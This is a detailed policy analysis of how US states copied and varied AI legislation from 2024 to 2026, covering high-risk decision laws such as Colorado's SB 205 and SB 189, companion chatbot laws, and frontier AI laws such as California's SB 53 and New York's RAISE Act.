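High-risk AI laws cover AI that makes or shapes important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending or housing. In the first three months of 2025, legislators in at least 20 states proposed such bills modeled on Colorado's 2024 act, SB 205, according to *US states aim to limit use of AI in workplace* (Miller, 2025). Many of those bills soon stalled, and Colorado replaced its own act in May 2026, before it took effect.

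### The Workday template

Workday sells human resources software, including AI tools for hiring, to more than half of the Fortune 500. By early 2024, its draft AI bill, marked confidential, was circulating among state lawmakers. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* found language similar to central parts of the draft in bills from California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island. Sponsors there may have taken the text from another state's bill.

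The most disputed passage limits the bill's rules to tools that a company developed and marketed, or "specifically modified," to be "the controlling factor in making a consequential decision." A consequential decision is roughly one with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person's access to something important, such as a job, a home or a loan. Bills in at least six states repeated the passage with very slight changes.

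The phrase "controlling factor" may be older than Workday's draft. Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), in *U.S. State AI Legislation*, trace it to California's AB 331 of 2023, which did not define it. Workday was openly involved in that bill's 2024 successor, AB 2930. A press release from the bill's sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, quoted a Workday executive saying the company was "pleased to have contributed to its development."

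Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. Software scores them all, a recruiter reads only the 50 highest-scoring applications, and the company hires one of those 50 people. The company can still argue that the recruiter made the decision and the software only helped. If that argument succeeds, the software isn't the controlling factor, and the company doesn't have to tell the other 950 applicants that AI ranked them. The wording also makes coverage depend on how the vendor built and marketed the tool. Read literally, it could exclude software marketed as an aid to recruiters, even if an employer lets the software reject people automatically.

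Workday defends the test as a way to separate decisions that AI controls from decisions made by an informed person who uses its suggestions and remains accountable. Rice and colleagues describe a related industry concern that a broader test could cover spreadsheets, calculators and scheduling software. Workday also calls impact assessments, in which a company examines its own system for risks, a "tried and tested tool."

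Critics told The Record that the test lets companies exempt themselves. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called it "a loophole that swallows the entire law." He said no company will admit that software controls its hiring unless there are independent audits. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said an employer claiming the exemption would not have to tell workers it used such a tool. The template also gives workers no right to sue.

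New York City's Local Law 144 offers some evidence for the critics. It requires audits and notices for hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. Rice and colleagues cite an investigation of 391 employers that found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Some of the 391 may not have used such tools, and the city's test differs from Workday's. Still, such low numbers gave legislators good reason to doubt a rule that lets employers decide whether it applies to them.

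### Templates from a civil rights group and a union

The Lawyers' Committee's Online Civil Rights Act addresses the same decisions through discrimination law. Its definition of discrimination has exceptions for companies that test their own systems for bias and for private clubs that civil rights law already exempts. Another exception covers efforts to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historic discrimination." According to Rice and colleagues, state bills commonly use these exceptions. Colorado's SB 205 had the diversity exception in almost the same words, and the federal government later challenged it in court.

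The Communications Workers of America's *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* contains criteria and examples rather than a bill that a legislator could file. The union wants rules for any system that makes or assists in employment decisions, which would clearly include the recruiter's software in the example. It also wants to let workers request human review of any decision, give unions the right to test systems independently, and ban the use of AI to identify union organizers.

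The union warns its members about "Workday Bills" in at least 11 states, a count it takes from an October 2024 presentation by the Center for Democracy and Technology. Colorado is on that list, yet the union also recommends Colorado's SB 205 as an example of pro-worker legislation. The list may refer to a different Colorado bill, or the label may be imprecise. SB 205 shared its basic structure with the bills critics disliked, including impact assessments that companies carry out themselves, but it covered more tools.

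The union says that Consumer Reports is writing a model bill to improve on SB 205 and that the UC Berkeley Labor Center is preparing a list of options for legislators. These proposals could add variety to the bills, although a template based on SB 205 will probably keep much of its design.

### The lawmakers' working group

State lawmakers also coordinated directly. By October 2024, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group had over 200 members from more than 45 states, according to its convener, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024). James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, chaired the group's bipartisan steering committee, which also included Robert Rodriguez, the main architect of Colorado's SB 205, and legislators from Virginia and Texas.

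The group connected people who were already exchanging text. Maroney told The Record that he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him their model bill. Another Workday executive presented the company's approach to the group on March 1, 2024. Clyde Shavers, a Washington state representative who worked with Workday and other technology companies on his bill, said legislatures should collaborate to avoid "opposing or discrete legal regimes." He and Maroney were trying to prevent a patchwork of state laws, so their bills were similar partly by design.

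In late 2024, 62 legislators from 32 states signed an open letter, which IAPP published, saying they planned to release draft model legislation by the start of January 2025. They agreed that people should know when AI makes a consequential decision about them and that humans should be able to oversee important systems. They also stressed that if some members released a model bill, it would not mean the others endorsed it.

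The Future of Privacy Forum withdrew on February 25, 2025, while many legislatures were in session. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, wrote that critics had made false claims about its role. He denied that it was trying to import European-style regulation or had worked on the Texas AI bill, which took a different approach. He did not name a new convener.

### The privacy-law precedent

Maroney had already seen this method work for data privacy. The Record reports that Amazon helped write privacy legislation that became a model for several states. Maroney sponsored Connecticut's version, and many other states later copied it, partly because of his work with the same group of legislators.

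That family is still growing. *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026* (Rice and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) adds Oklahoma and Alabama to the states with comprehensive privacy laws and describes the patchwork as "Bigger and the Same." According to the paper, the SECURE Data Act, a bill from House Republicans, reflects the minimum that most state laws share. The bill would also override state law, so a design that companies helped spread among the states could become the national rule.

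Copied laws can diverge after they pass. Connecticut has amended its privacy law several times, and its 2026 changes include a registry of data brokers and a ban on selling people's precise location data. Only a few other states have either rule.

The AI bills borrowed from this family too. Most define a consequential decision partly by its "legal or similarly significant effects," a phrase from European privacy law that several state privacy laws also use. But supporters of the AI bills never settled on a version that both companies and advocacy groups would accept. Rice and colleagues found that neither side liked even Colorado's compromise test. That may help explain why many states passed privacy laws but few passed the AI bills.

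### The shared design and its variations

High-risk AI bills usually divide responsibility between developers and deployers. In the hiring example, the vendor would test the software and tell the employer about its intended uses and limits. The employer would assess the risk of discrimination, maintain a program to manage it, and tell applicants about the software. Rejected applicants could typically get an explanation, correct wrong information and appeal. The state attorney general would enforce the law.

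The bills tend to cover the same subjects: education, employment, housing, lending, health care, insurance, legal services and essential government services. Rice and colleagues also found wide agreement on the definition of AI, which most lawmakers took from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body. Thierer's warning about multiple definitions of AI seems overstated for this family of bills, but Thierer was right that states would disagree about how much influence AI must have on a decision.

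Connecticut's SB 2 of 2024 shows how that test could change. The Record found Workday's language in the bill in early 2024, when Maroney was still revising it. Rice and colleagues credit the same bill with introducing "substantial factor," a lower threshold than "controlling factor." SB 2 did not become law, but Colorado's SB 205 used the new phrase to cover AI output that assists in making a decision and can alter the outcome. The recruiter's software would qualify, because a different score could have moved an applicant into the top 50.

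The bills also set different rules on discrimination. California's AB 331 and early versions of AB 2930 broadly banned deployers from using tools that resulted in algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful or unjustified differences in how AI treats or affects protected groups. A later version of AB 2930 banned a tool only if an impact assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination. SB 205 and SB 2 instead required reasonable care to prevent it. Under SB 205, a company that followed the act's other requirements would be presumed to have taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise.

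If a carefully tested hiring tool still discriminated against older applicants, the employer could be liable under the early California text but would have a good defense in Colorado. The two bills therefore take different approaches to liability, even though both assign duties to developers and deployers and require impact assessments.

Virginia's HB 2094 got further in 2025 than most of the bills modeled on Colorado's act, passing the legislature before the governor vetoed it. According to Miller, similar bills in Maryland and New Mexico stalled after the technology industry opposed them. Miller describes the 20 states' bills as modeled on Colorado's act, but that doesn't mean they copied its text. The ACLU and Brown comparison found few close matches with the Workday or Lawyers' Committee templates.

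Connecticut has since adopted narrower rules. Rice and Zweifel-Keegan list it among the states that added rules on automated decisions to their privacy laws in 2025. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that a newer law, the CART Act, began to impose duties on October 1, 2026, including one that requires employers to disclose in certain layoff notices whether AI was involved.

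### Colorado's delay, lawsuit and repeal

In an August 2025 special session, legislators postponed SB 205's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026 (CAID, *State Spotlight*, 2026). In October 2025, Governor Jared Polis convened an AI policy working group, which included consumer groups, hospitals, small businesses and large technology companies. In March 2026, the working group unanimously proposed replacing the act.

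xAI sued on April 9, before the legislature had acted. In its complaint, xAI (2026) argued that SB 205 violated the First Amendment by forcing developers to make their systems' speech conform to a "State-enforced orthodoxy." The federal government joined the case on April 24, the Trump administration's first move in court against a state AI law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The Justice Department (2026) argued that SB 205 violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection in two ways: by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their systems affect groups such as races and sexes, and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

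The second objection was to the exception that also appears in the Lawyers' Committee's template. If a court had struck it down, every bill that included it would have had the same problem, whatever its test for coverage. The first objection would apply to even more bills, because most leading proposals in this family addressed algorithmic discrimination. The bills therefore shared legal risks, although courts have not yet ruled on either argument.

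Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 189, on May 1. It passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The two laws differ in most of their main provisions:

| | SB 205 (2024) | SB 189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Assists a decision and could alter the outcome | Is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
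| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty of care; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk program and impact assessments | Required | Not required |
| After an unfavorable decision | Explanation, correction and appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of facts, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, with 60 days to fix a violation, where possible, until 2030 |
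| Start date | June 30, 2026, after a delay; never took effect | January 1, 2027 |

Under the enacted text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the recruiter's software would still count because the definition of influence includes ranking and scoring. The employer could give the required advance notice through a prominent public posting. It would then have to explain the software's role to each of the 950 rejected applicants within 30 days. The applicants could ask for a review by a trained person with authority to change the decision who does not simply defer to the software. But the employer might argue that 950 such reviews would not be commercially reasonable.

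SB 189 also allocates fault between developers and deployers in lawsuits under existing discrimination law. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, it voids contract terms that would protect either of them from the cost of its own violations. An employer therefore can't use a contract to make its software vendor pay for the employer's own discrimination. The new law doesn't define algorithmic discrimination, so the diversity exception is gone. Sponsors in other states who copied SB 205 would need to make these changes themselves.

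The court's pause on enforcement continued after the legislature replaced SB 205. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung's *Minute Order* (2026), issued on April 27, bars the attorney general from enforcing SB 205 or any replacement passed in the same session. It covers all violations up to 14 days after the court rules on a request from xAI to block the law. xAI can make that request until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* showed no request or ruling by mid-November.

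The attorney general must adopt the rules by January 1, 2027. If he waits until the deadline, xAI could file as late as the end of January, so SB 189 would take effect before he could enforce it. He has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months to comply, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

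### Whether the other states were learning

SB 205 never governed a hiring or lending decision, so the states that declined to adopt its design had no results to judge it by. Their refusal therefore doesn't show that they were learning from another state's experiment, as they would in a laboratory system.

Virginia's veto and the setbacks in Maryland and New Mexico came before April 2025. Colorado did not delay its act until August 2025 or replace it until May 2026, so those states could not have learned from either decision. They did know that Polis had warned about complexity when he signed SB 205. They could also have studied New York City's experience with Local Law 144, which offered evidence about notices and audits but not about a duty of reasonable care.

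Legislators may have learned about the likely cost of compliance from companies' testimony. That cost would be a legitimate reason to reject a bill, but not evidence about the results of such laws. If the same companies and trade groups made the same case in many states, the states' decisions were not independent. For example, if the errors in 20 states' decisions had an average correlation of 0.3, those decisions would provide only about as much information as three independent ones.

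Rice and Zweifel-Keegan offer another reason the decisions might be related. They attribute the states' turn toward narrower AI laws in 2025 to federal messaging about innovation, which reached every legislature at once.

Colorado's own retreat is a better example of learning, though still not of learning from results. The governor's group found a proposal that both its consumer advocates and its technology companies could support, and other legislatures can use this to judge what is politically possible. They can't infer that the original duties would have failed, because Colorado could have retreated whether the law was too costly or merely unpopular.

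Economists predict that states will wait for others to try risky policies first. Colorado was set to be the first state to impose a duty of care for high-risk AI, but it dropped the duty before it took effect, and no other state has tried one instead. Whether such a duty would make AI decisions fairer is as uncertain as it was in 2024.

Researchers may soon have results from narrower rules. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that California's new regulations on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027. They apply only when a business makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, a higher threshold than Colorado's. Where they apply, people can often opt out in advance or appeal to someone who can reverse the decision. Comparing the two states would be useful, but Colorado's attorney general may be unable to enforce SB 189 for its first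 weeks or months, so early differences could reflect the court order as much as the rules.

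## Chatbot bills: shared text with small changes that alter who is covered

Far more chatbot bills than high-risk AI bills have become law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, up from the group's early count of 98 in 34. The group reported that Democrats had introduced 53 percent of the first 98 and Republicans 46 percent.

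The sponsors were reacting to the same events. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harms from chatbots, many involving children. Bills often address complaints that families made in court, such as that chatbots foster emotional dependence. These events can explain why so many legislatures took up the subject at once, but not why bills in several states share whole clauses.

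### Laws in twelve states

Tobey and colleagues count twelve states that had laws on companion chatbots, or on conversational chatbots more generally, by the end of October 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by September. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The count leaves out Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, which passed chatbot laws in 2025. Arizona's legislature also passed a bill, but the governor vetoed it in June 2026.

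California and New York have each since added a second, stricter law. California's SB 1119, signed on September 10, limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the bill. New York's law, signed on October 28, prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot interacts with a child (Levy 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

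### Which bill came first

Published accounts differ on where the 2026 bills came from. NPR describes bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington as largely modeled on California's SB 243 of 2025. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, published in March 2026, compares bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with Oregon's SB 1546, which had just passed. *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, a 2026 summary by the law firm Orrick, says Idaho's act closely follows Nebraska's.

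The dates rule out Oregon's introduced bill as the source of all six. Arizona's bill was introduced on January 15, according to *HB 2311* (2026), a page on the legislation-tracking site FastDemocracy. Nebraska's followed on January 21. Oregon's was introduced on February 2 and Idaho's on February 13, according to the site's pages *SB 1546* (2026) and *S 1297* (2026). Oregon's sponsors filed their bill before the session, so a draft could have circulated in January, but the wording also suggests a different source.

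California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice when an ordinary user could be "misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human." Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026) repeats those words exactly, while Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has the same rule in different words. Nebraska's drafter must therefore have taken this clause from California's text or a copy of it, not from Oregon's bill.

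Oregon may also have copied a clause from Nebraska. Nebraska's bill requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from making statements to minors that would pass for a human's, and it gives four examples, including claims to be sentient and simulated emotional dependence. Oregon's law has nearly the same list. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's summary of the amended bill marks the requirement as an addition, and the amendment came after Nebraska's bill was public. Oregon's legislators may have taken the requirement from Nebraska or Arizona, or all three states may have used the same unpublished draft.

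Oregon's definition of a companion also resembles the one in New York's 2025 law, which looks at whether a chatbot remembers users and starts emotional conversations. Its three-hour reminders for minors and minimum damages of $1,000 match those in California's SB 243. The Oregon and Nebraska texts are better described as each drawing on SB 243 than as one deriving from the other.

The bills in Arizona, Idaho and Nebraska are much closer to one another. All three regulate a "conversational AI service" (Nebraska spells out "artificial intelligence"), and their definitions of it share 31 consecutive words. They also share unusual details, such as a ban on giving minors points "at unpredictable intervals" to keep them engaged. Iowa's *Senate File 2417* belongs to the same group, but it rearranges the definition enough to break up many of the matching strings.

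Legislators in Idaho and Nebraska made the same corrections. Both bills originally defined an operator as someone who "develops and makes available" a chatbot. A company that licensed a finished chatbot from another firm could have argued that it had no duties because it had not developed the chatbot. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297, As Amended* (2026) drops "develops and," and so does the amendment that Nebraska's committee adopted. Both states also changed the clause that protects model developers from liability for other companies' chatbots, so that it refers to a "third-party operator." The two committees were probably working from the same revised draft or following each other's edits.

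Nebraska's bill also shows how easily a count can miss a copied law. Transformer expected LB 1185 to die in committee, and it never became law under its own number. Legislators instead moved its provisions into LB 525 (LegiScan, *NE LB525*, 2026), which the governor approved on April 14 (Nebraska Legislature, *Legislative Bill 525*, 2026). The other half of LB 525 protects farmers' data, so a similarity score for the whole document would understate how much its chatbot rules match Idaho's.

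The text these states borrowed from California was a compromise. An earlier version of SB 243 required regular independent audits with public summaries, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted law does not. Governing reported in 2025 that the bill had narrowed considerably and lost support in the process. Levy reports that California's new law brings independent audits back. States that copied the 2025 text would have to add them separately.

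### Three changes and one teenager

Transformer found three differences between the six bills and Oregon's law. Most of the bills exempted chatbots housed in another service, all limited private lawsuits to some degree, and all used careful wording about when a company must treat a user as a child.

Suppose a photo-sharing app has a built-in chatbot that acts as a friend. It remembers earlier conversations, asks users how they are feeling and talks with them about their lives. A 15-year-old talks to it every night. Her account gives her age as 19, but she has told the chatbot that she is in ninth grade.

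| | California SB 243 | Oregon SB 1546 | Idaho S 1297, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Able to meet a user's social needs | Designed to simulate a relationship | Public services that mainly simulate human conversation |
| Chatbot inside another app | No general exemption | No general exemption | Exempt if the app is not itself a conversational AI service |
| When extra duties to minors apply | Operator knows the user is a minor | Operator knows or has reason to believe it | User has an account, and operator has actual knowledge or reasonable certainty |
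| Who can sue under the law | Injured person | Injured person | Attorney general |

#### Chatbots housed in another service

In California and Oregon, the photo app's chatbot would probably count as a companion, so the company would need a plan for responding to suicidal messages from users of any age. In Idaho, the chatbot would probably be exempt because it is a feature of an app mainly for sharing photos. The company would then have no duties under the law to this girl or any other user.

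If the company released the same chatbot as a separate app, Idaho's law would apply, even though the chatbot would be no more or less dangerous. Idaho's definition, unlike California's, can also cover a conversational service that never acts as a friend. A company could therefore have more duties for a bland stand-alone chatbot than for an intimate one inside a social network.

According to Transformer, all of the six bills except Georgia's had this exemption in March. The Idaho clause exempts a chatbot based on where a company puts it, regardless of what it does there. A narrower version would make sense for a help button in a tax program, which poses little risk of emotional dependence. But Idaho already has separate exemptions for customer service and for tools limited to a narrow topic, so it did not need such a broad clause to protect those uses.

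#### Knowing that a user is a minor

Even if the photo app's chatbot were covered everywhere, the company's duties to the girl would differ by state. In Oregon, her remark about ninth grade would give the company reason to believe she is a minor, so it would have to remind her to take breaks and try to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest. In California, the company could answer that it did not know her age because her account said 19. In Idaho, if her lawyers could sue, they would have to argue that one remark made the company reasonably certain she is a minor.

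Idaho's extra protections apply only to a "minor account holder," so children who use a chatbot without an account would have less protection there. Jai Jaisimha, a cofounder of the Transparency Coalition, called such provisions a "technical loophole" in an interview with Transformer.

One argument against stricter tests is privacy. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that even Hawaii's wording could push companies to verify ages or collect too much data about how people behave. A company that has to notice signs that a user is a child has a reason to look for them in everyone's conversations. The disagreement is partly about whether it is worse to treat a child as an adult or to make adults prove their age.

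#### Lawsuits by injured users

If the chatbot encouraged the girl to hurt herself, her family could sue under SB 243 in California or SB 1546 in Oregon. Both laws allow the greater of actual damages and $1,000 per violation. In Idaho, the family would have to ask the attorney general to act.

In mid-March, Gluck and Fryc's (2026) tracker listed ten pending bills that had passed at least one chamber. Seven of them left enforcement to the attorney general alone. The list included two rival bills from Hawaii. HB 1782 let injured people sue, but SB 3001, which became law, did not.

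Businesses have long argued that private suits encourage frivolous claims. Jaisimha replies that some attorneys general lack the staff and money to enforce these laws. Attorneys general can bring large cases, and Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws. But such a case does little for a family harmed by a smaller company.

Idaho also limits how much the attorney general can recover. The penalty is $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator, unless actual damages are higher. If a company failed to give 10,000 children the required notice and a court counted each child as one violation, the cap would reduce the penalties from $10 million to $500,000, or $50 per child.

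Some bills add a few words that could affect lawsuits under other laws. Nebraska's original bill did not create a private right of action. Idaho's text and the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2311* (2026) add that nothing in them supports one "under any other law." A family could still sue for negligence, but the company could argue that the family can't use a violation of the chatbot law to support its case. SB 243, by contrast, expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws.

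### Google's part in the bills

Public records show that Google supported some of these bills. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists Tim Hruza, representing Google, among six people who spoke for the bill at its February hearing. Nobody spoke against it. Emily Allen of the industry association Tech Nebraska praised the bill for neither allowing private lawsuits nor making developers automatically liable for what other companies do with their products, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*. The bill also had support from outside the industry, including from a psychologist worried about children using chatbots as therapists.

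Transformer reported that a Google representative suggested edits to Hawaii's bill at a hearing in March. Google had backed the bills in Hawaii and Arizona. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exemptions or the company's role. Bagchi said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with lawmakers.

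NPR went further in September, with a headline describing Google as "drafting AI chatbot laws around the country." It reported that technology companies had heavy input into many state bills and that some of the resulting laws exempt most of the most popular chatbots. The matching clauses and amendments in Idaho and Nebraska fit that account, but they don't show who wrote them, since a trade group, a legislators' network or one state's drafting office could have supplied the same text. Google's testimony is in the official record, but the claim that it drafted the laws rests on NPR's reporting.

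Whether the laws exempt the most popular chatbots depends on the type of law. Idaho's exemption would cover an assistant inside a search page or a messaging app. A stand-alone service such as ChatGPT seems to meet Idaho's definition, unless its owner can show that it doesn't primarily simulate human conversation. Oregon's law could cover fewer of these services because it applies only to systems designed to simulate a relationship, and the makers of general assistants can say they designed them to answer questions.

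### The People-First Chatbot Bill

In January 2026, the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and the children's advocacy group Fairplay published their own model bill, Winters, Williams and Bouffard's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026). More than 70 organizations have endorsed it, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*.

The bill covers all chatbots and protects users of every age. In the example, it would apply to the photo app's chatbot, and the company's basic duties to the girl would not depend on knowing her age. She would see a notice that she was talking to a machine before the conversation began, every hour after that, and whenever she asked. The company could not use her conversations to choose which ads to show her, and it would have to assess the chatbot for risks every month.

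The largest difference is that a provider would be liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if it had taken all reasonable care. Companies would have a strong incentive to prevent harms that regulators had not thought of, but they might also withdraw useful services because testing would not protect them from a claim. Most of the enacted laws instead require "reasonable measures," so a company that takes them has a defense if its chatbot causes harm.

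The template is partly copied, as Winters and colleagues say they used language from existing laws and bills where they could. Their definition of a "model" shares 24 consecutive words with SB 243's definition of artificial intelligence. Software that searched for shared text would therefore link the consumer groups' bill to a law that NPR says consumer advocates regard as friendly to industry. The shared words define AI, but the two texts impose very different duties on the companies that sell it.

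There appears to be no public record of a state bill based on the People-First template. If one is introduced, comparing texts might not show that it came from the template, because the sponsor could have taken the same passages directly from the laws that Winters and colleagues used.

### How the enacted laws compare

Lawyers who have compared the twelve laws emphasize their similarity. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a common structure, with a few duties to all users and a longer list of duties to minors. All the laws place these duties on the company that offers the chatbot to the public, even if another company built the underlying model.

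The laws all require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI, but they differ on how often. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares eleven of them:

| Reminder that the user is talking to AI | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
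| Every three hours for adults and every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

A company could satisfy all eleven intervals by reminding adults every three hours and minors every hour. This makes the different intervals easy to manage, but the company would still have to check the wording and placement of each notice.

Every state also requires a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the plan to threats against other people, and Georgia and Washington extend it to eating disorders. Oregon requires companies to use clinical expertise to decide what a chatbot should do when a user remains in danger after receiving a hotline number. Tobey and colleagues identify Hawaii as the only other state that refers even indirectly to clinical practice, because its law requires "evidence-based methods" of measuring suicidal thoughts. But California's SB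 243 uses the same phrase for the same purpose, so Hawaii probably borrowed it.

Duties to minors vary more. Tobey and colleagues found extra duties to minors in ten of the twelve laws, all but New York's and Rhode Island's. New York's October law adds them, which leaves only Rhode Island without them. Most of these states require reasonable measures to block sexual content, manipulation and emotional dependence. Connecticut instead forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. A company with good but imperfect filters might comply with Oregon's law but be unable to offer the same chatbot to minors in Connecticut.

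Two of the six bills that Transformer examined, Colorado's and Georgia's, became stricter about age. Both states now require companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages, although Georgia's requirement depends on the risk of sexual content. If the law covered its chatbot, the photo app's owner in the example could not rely solely on the age the girl had entered.

The states also differ on enforcement. California, Oregon and Washington let injured people sue, while New York's 2025 law gives enforcement to the attorney general alone, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. New York's second law keeps public enforcement but sets higher penalties, up to $25,000 per violation, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. That law also requires several ways to check age, at least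 one of which can't depend on government identification.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that, of the two newest laws, California's relies on safety assessments, testing and audits, while New York's bans categories of behavior. She thinks New York's categories are so broad that it is unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behavior begins. Under California's law, a company could complete its assessments and still release a harmful product. Because the two laws take different approaches, a flaw in one is less likely to be shared by the other than if both had copied SB 243.

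### Measuring diversity of scope

Eichen and Leong regard scope as the most consequential difference among the twelve laws and sort them into three types. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have the broadest type, which covers public services that primarily simulate human conversation. The other eight states are divided between two narrower types. If a and b are the numbers of states in those two types, and the three types have nothing in common, Leinster and Cobbold's index of order 2 is:

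D = 12² / (4² + a² + b²), where a + b = 8

An even split of four and four gives D = 3.0, the highest possible value for three types. The most uneven split, seven and one, gives about 2.2. The twelve laws are therefore as diverse in scope as two to three equally common designs.

Tobey and colleagues use two groups and place Connecticut with the broad laws. That makes five broad laws and seven that focus on chatbots able to sustain a relationship:

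D = 12² / (5² + 7²) ≈ 1.9

Setting the similarity between types to zero makes the laws look as diverse as possible. But Tobey and colleagues' two groups may overlap, since a chatbot that acts as a friend in its own app could fall under both. If the similarity between the groups were 0.5, diversity (D) would fall to about 1.3.

These figures measure only scope. Colorado and Idaho count as identical, although Colorado requires companies to estimate users' ages and Idaho's amended bill does not. California and Oregon count as similar or identical in Tobey and colleagues' grouping, although the 15-year-old's remark about ninth grade could trigger extra duties in Oregon but not in California.

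## Frontier AI laws: deliberate alignment in California, New York and Illinois

There is little doubt about which states copied which in the frontier AI laws. These laws apply to developers of the general-purpose models trained with the most computing power, and are meant to prevent catastrophic harm. California passed the first in September 2025, New York rewrote its law to match, and Illinois lawmakers openly modeled a third on both. Illinois also added an annual independent audit, which neither of the other states requires.

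### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was much stricter. Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to have safety protocols and a way to shut a model down completely before they began training it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and hire an outside auditor every year. A first violation could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30 percent.

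Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and convened a working group on frontier models, which reported in June 2025. In NBC News' *Anthropic backs California bill that would mandate AI transparency measures*, Wiener says he modeled the next bill, SB 53, on that report. He describes SB 53 as focused on transparency and SB 1047 as "more of a liability-focused bill."

Legislators narrowed SB 53 further to answer its opponents. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill (2025), legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers.

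The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework," a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. But each company decides how much risk is too much and which safeguards to use.

### What New York's bill lost and gained

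New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after negotiating amendments that would bring it close to California's law. She signed those amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the main changes:

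| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $100 million spent on computing | All frontier developers, with most duties on those with over $500 million in revenue |
| Harm addressed | "Critical harm," with a strict test of the developer's responsibility | "Catastrophic risk," as in California |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
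| Safety plan | Required | Required, with more detail on governance and safeguards |
| Report on each new model | Not required | Required |
| Disclosure of owners | Not required | Required |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The largest loss from the original bill was its ban on releasing dangerous models. For example, a company's tests might show that its new model could help an amateur make a deadly virus. The original bill would have barred the company from releasing the model if the risk was unreasonable, whatever its own policy allowed. The final law requires the company to publish a summary of the test results and follow its framework, so it can legally release the model if the framework allows release with extra monitoring.

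The amendments also expanded the information the state receives and created an office to handle it. Large developers must tell the office who owns them and pay for its work. The office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, a power no agency has under SB 53.

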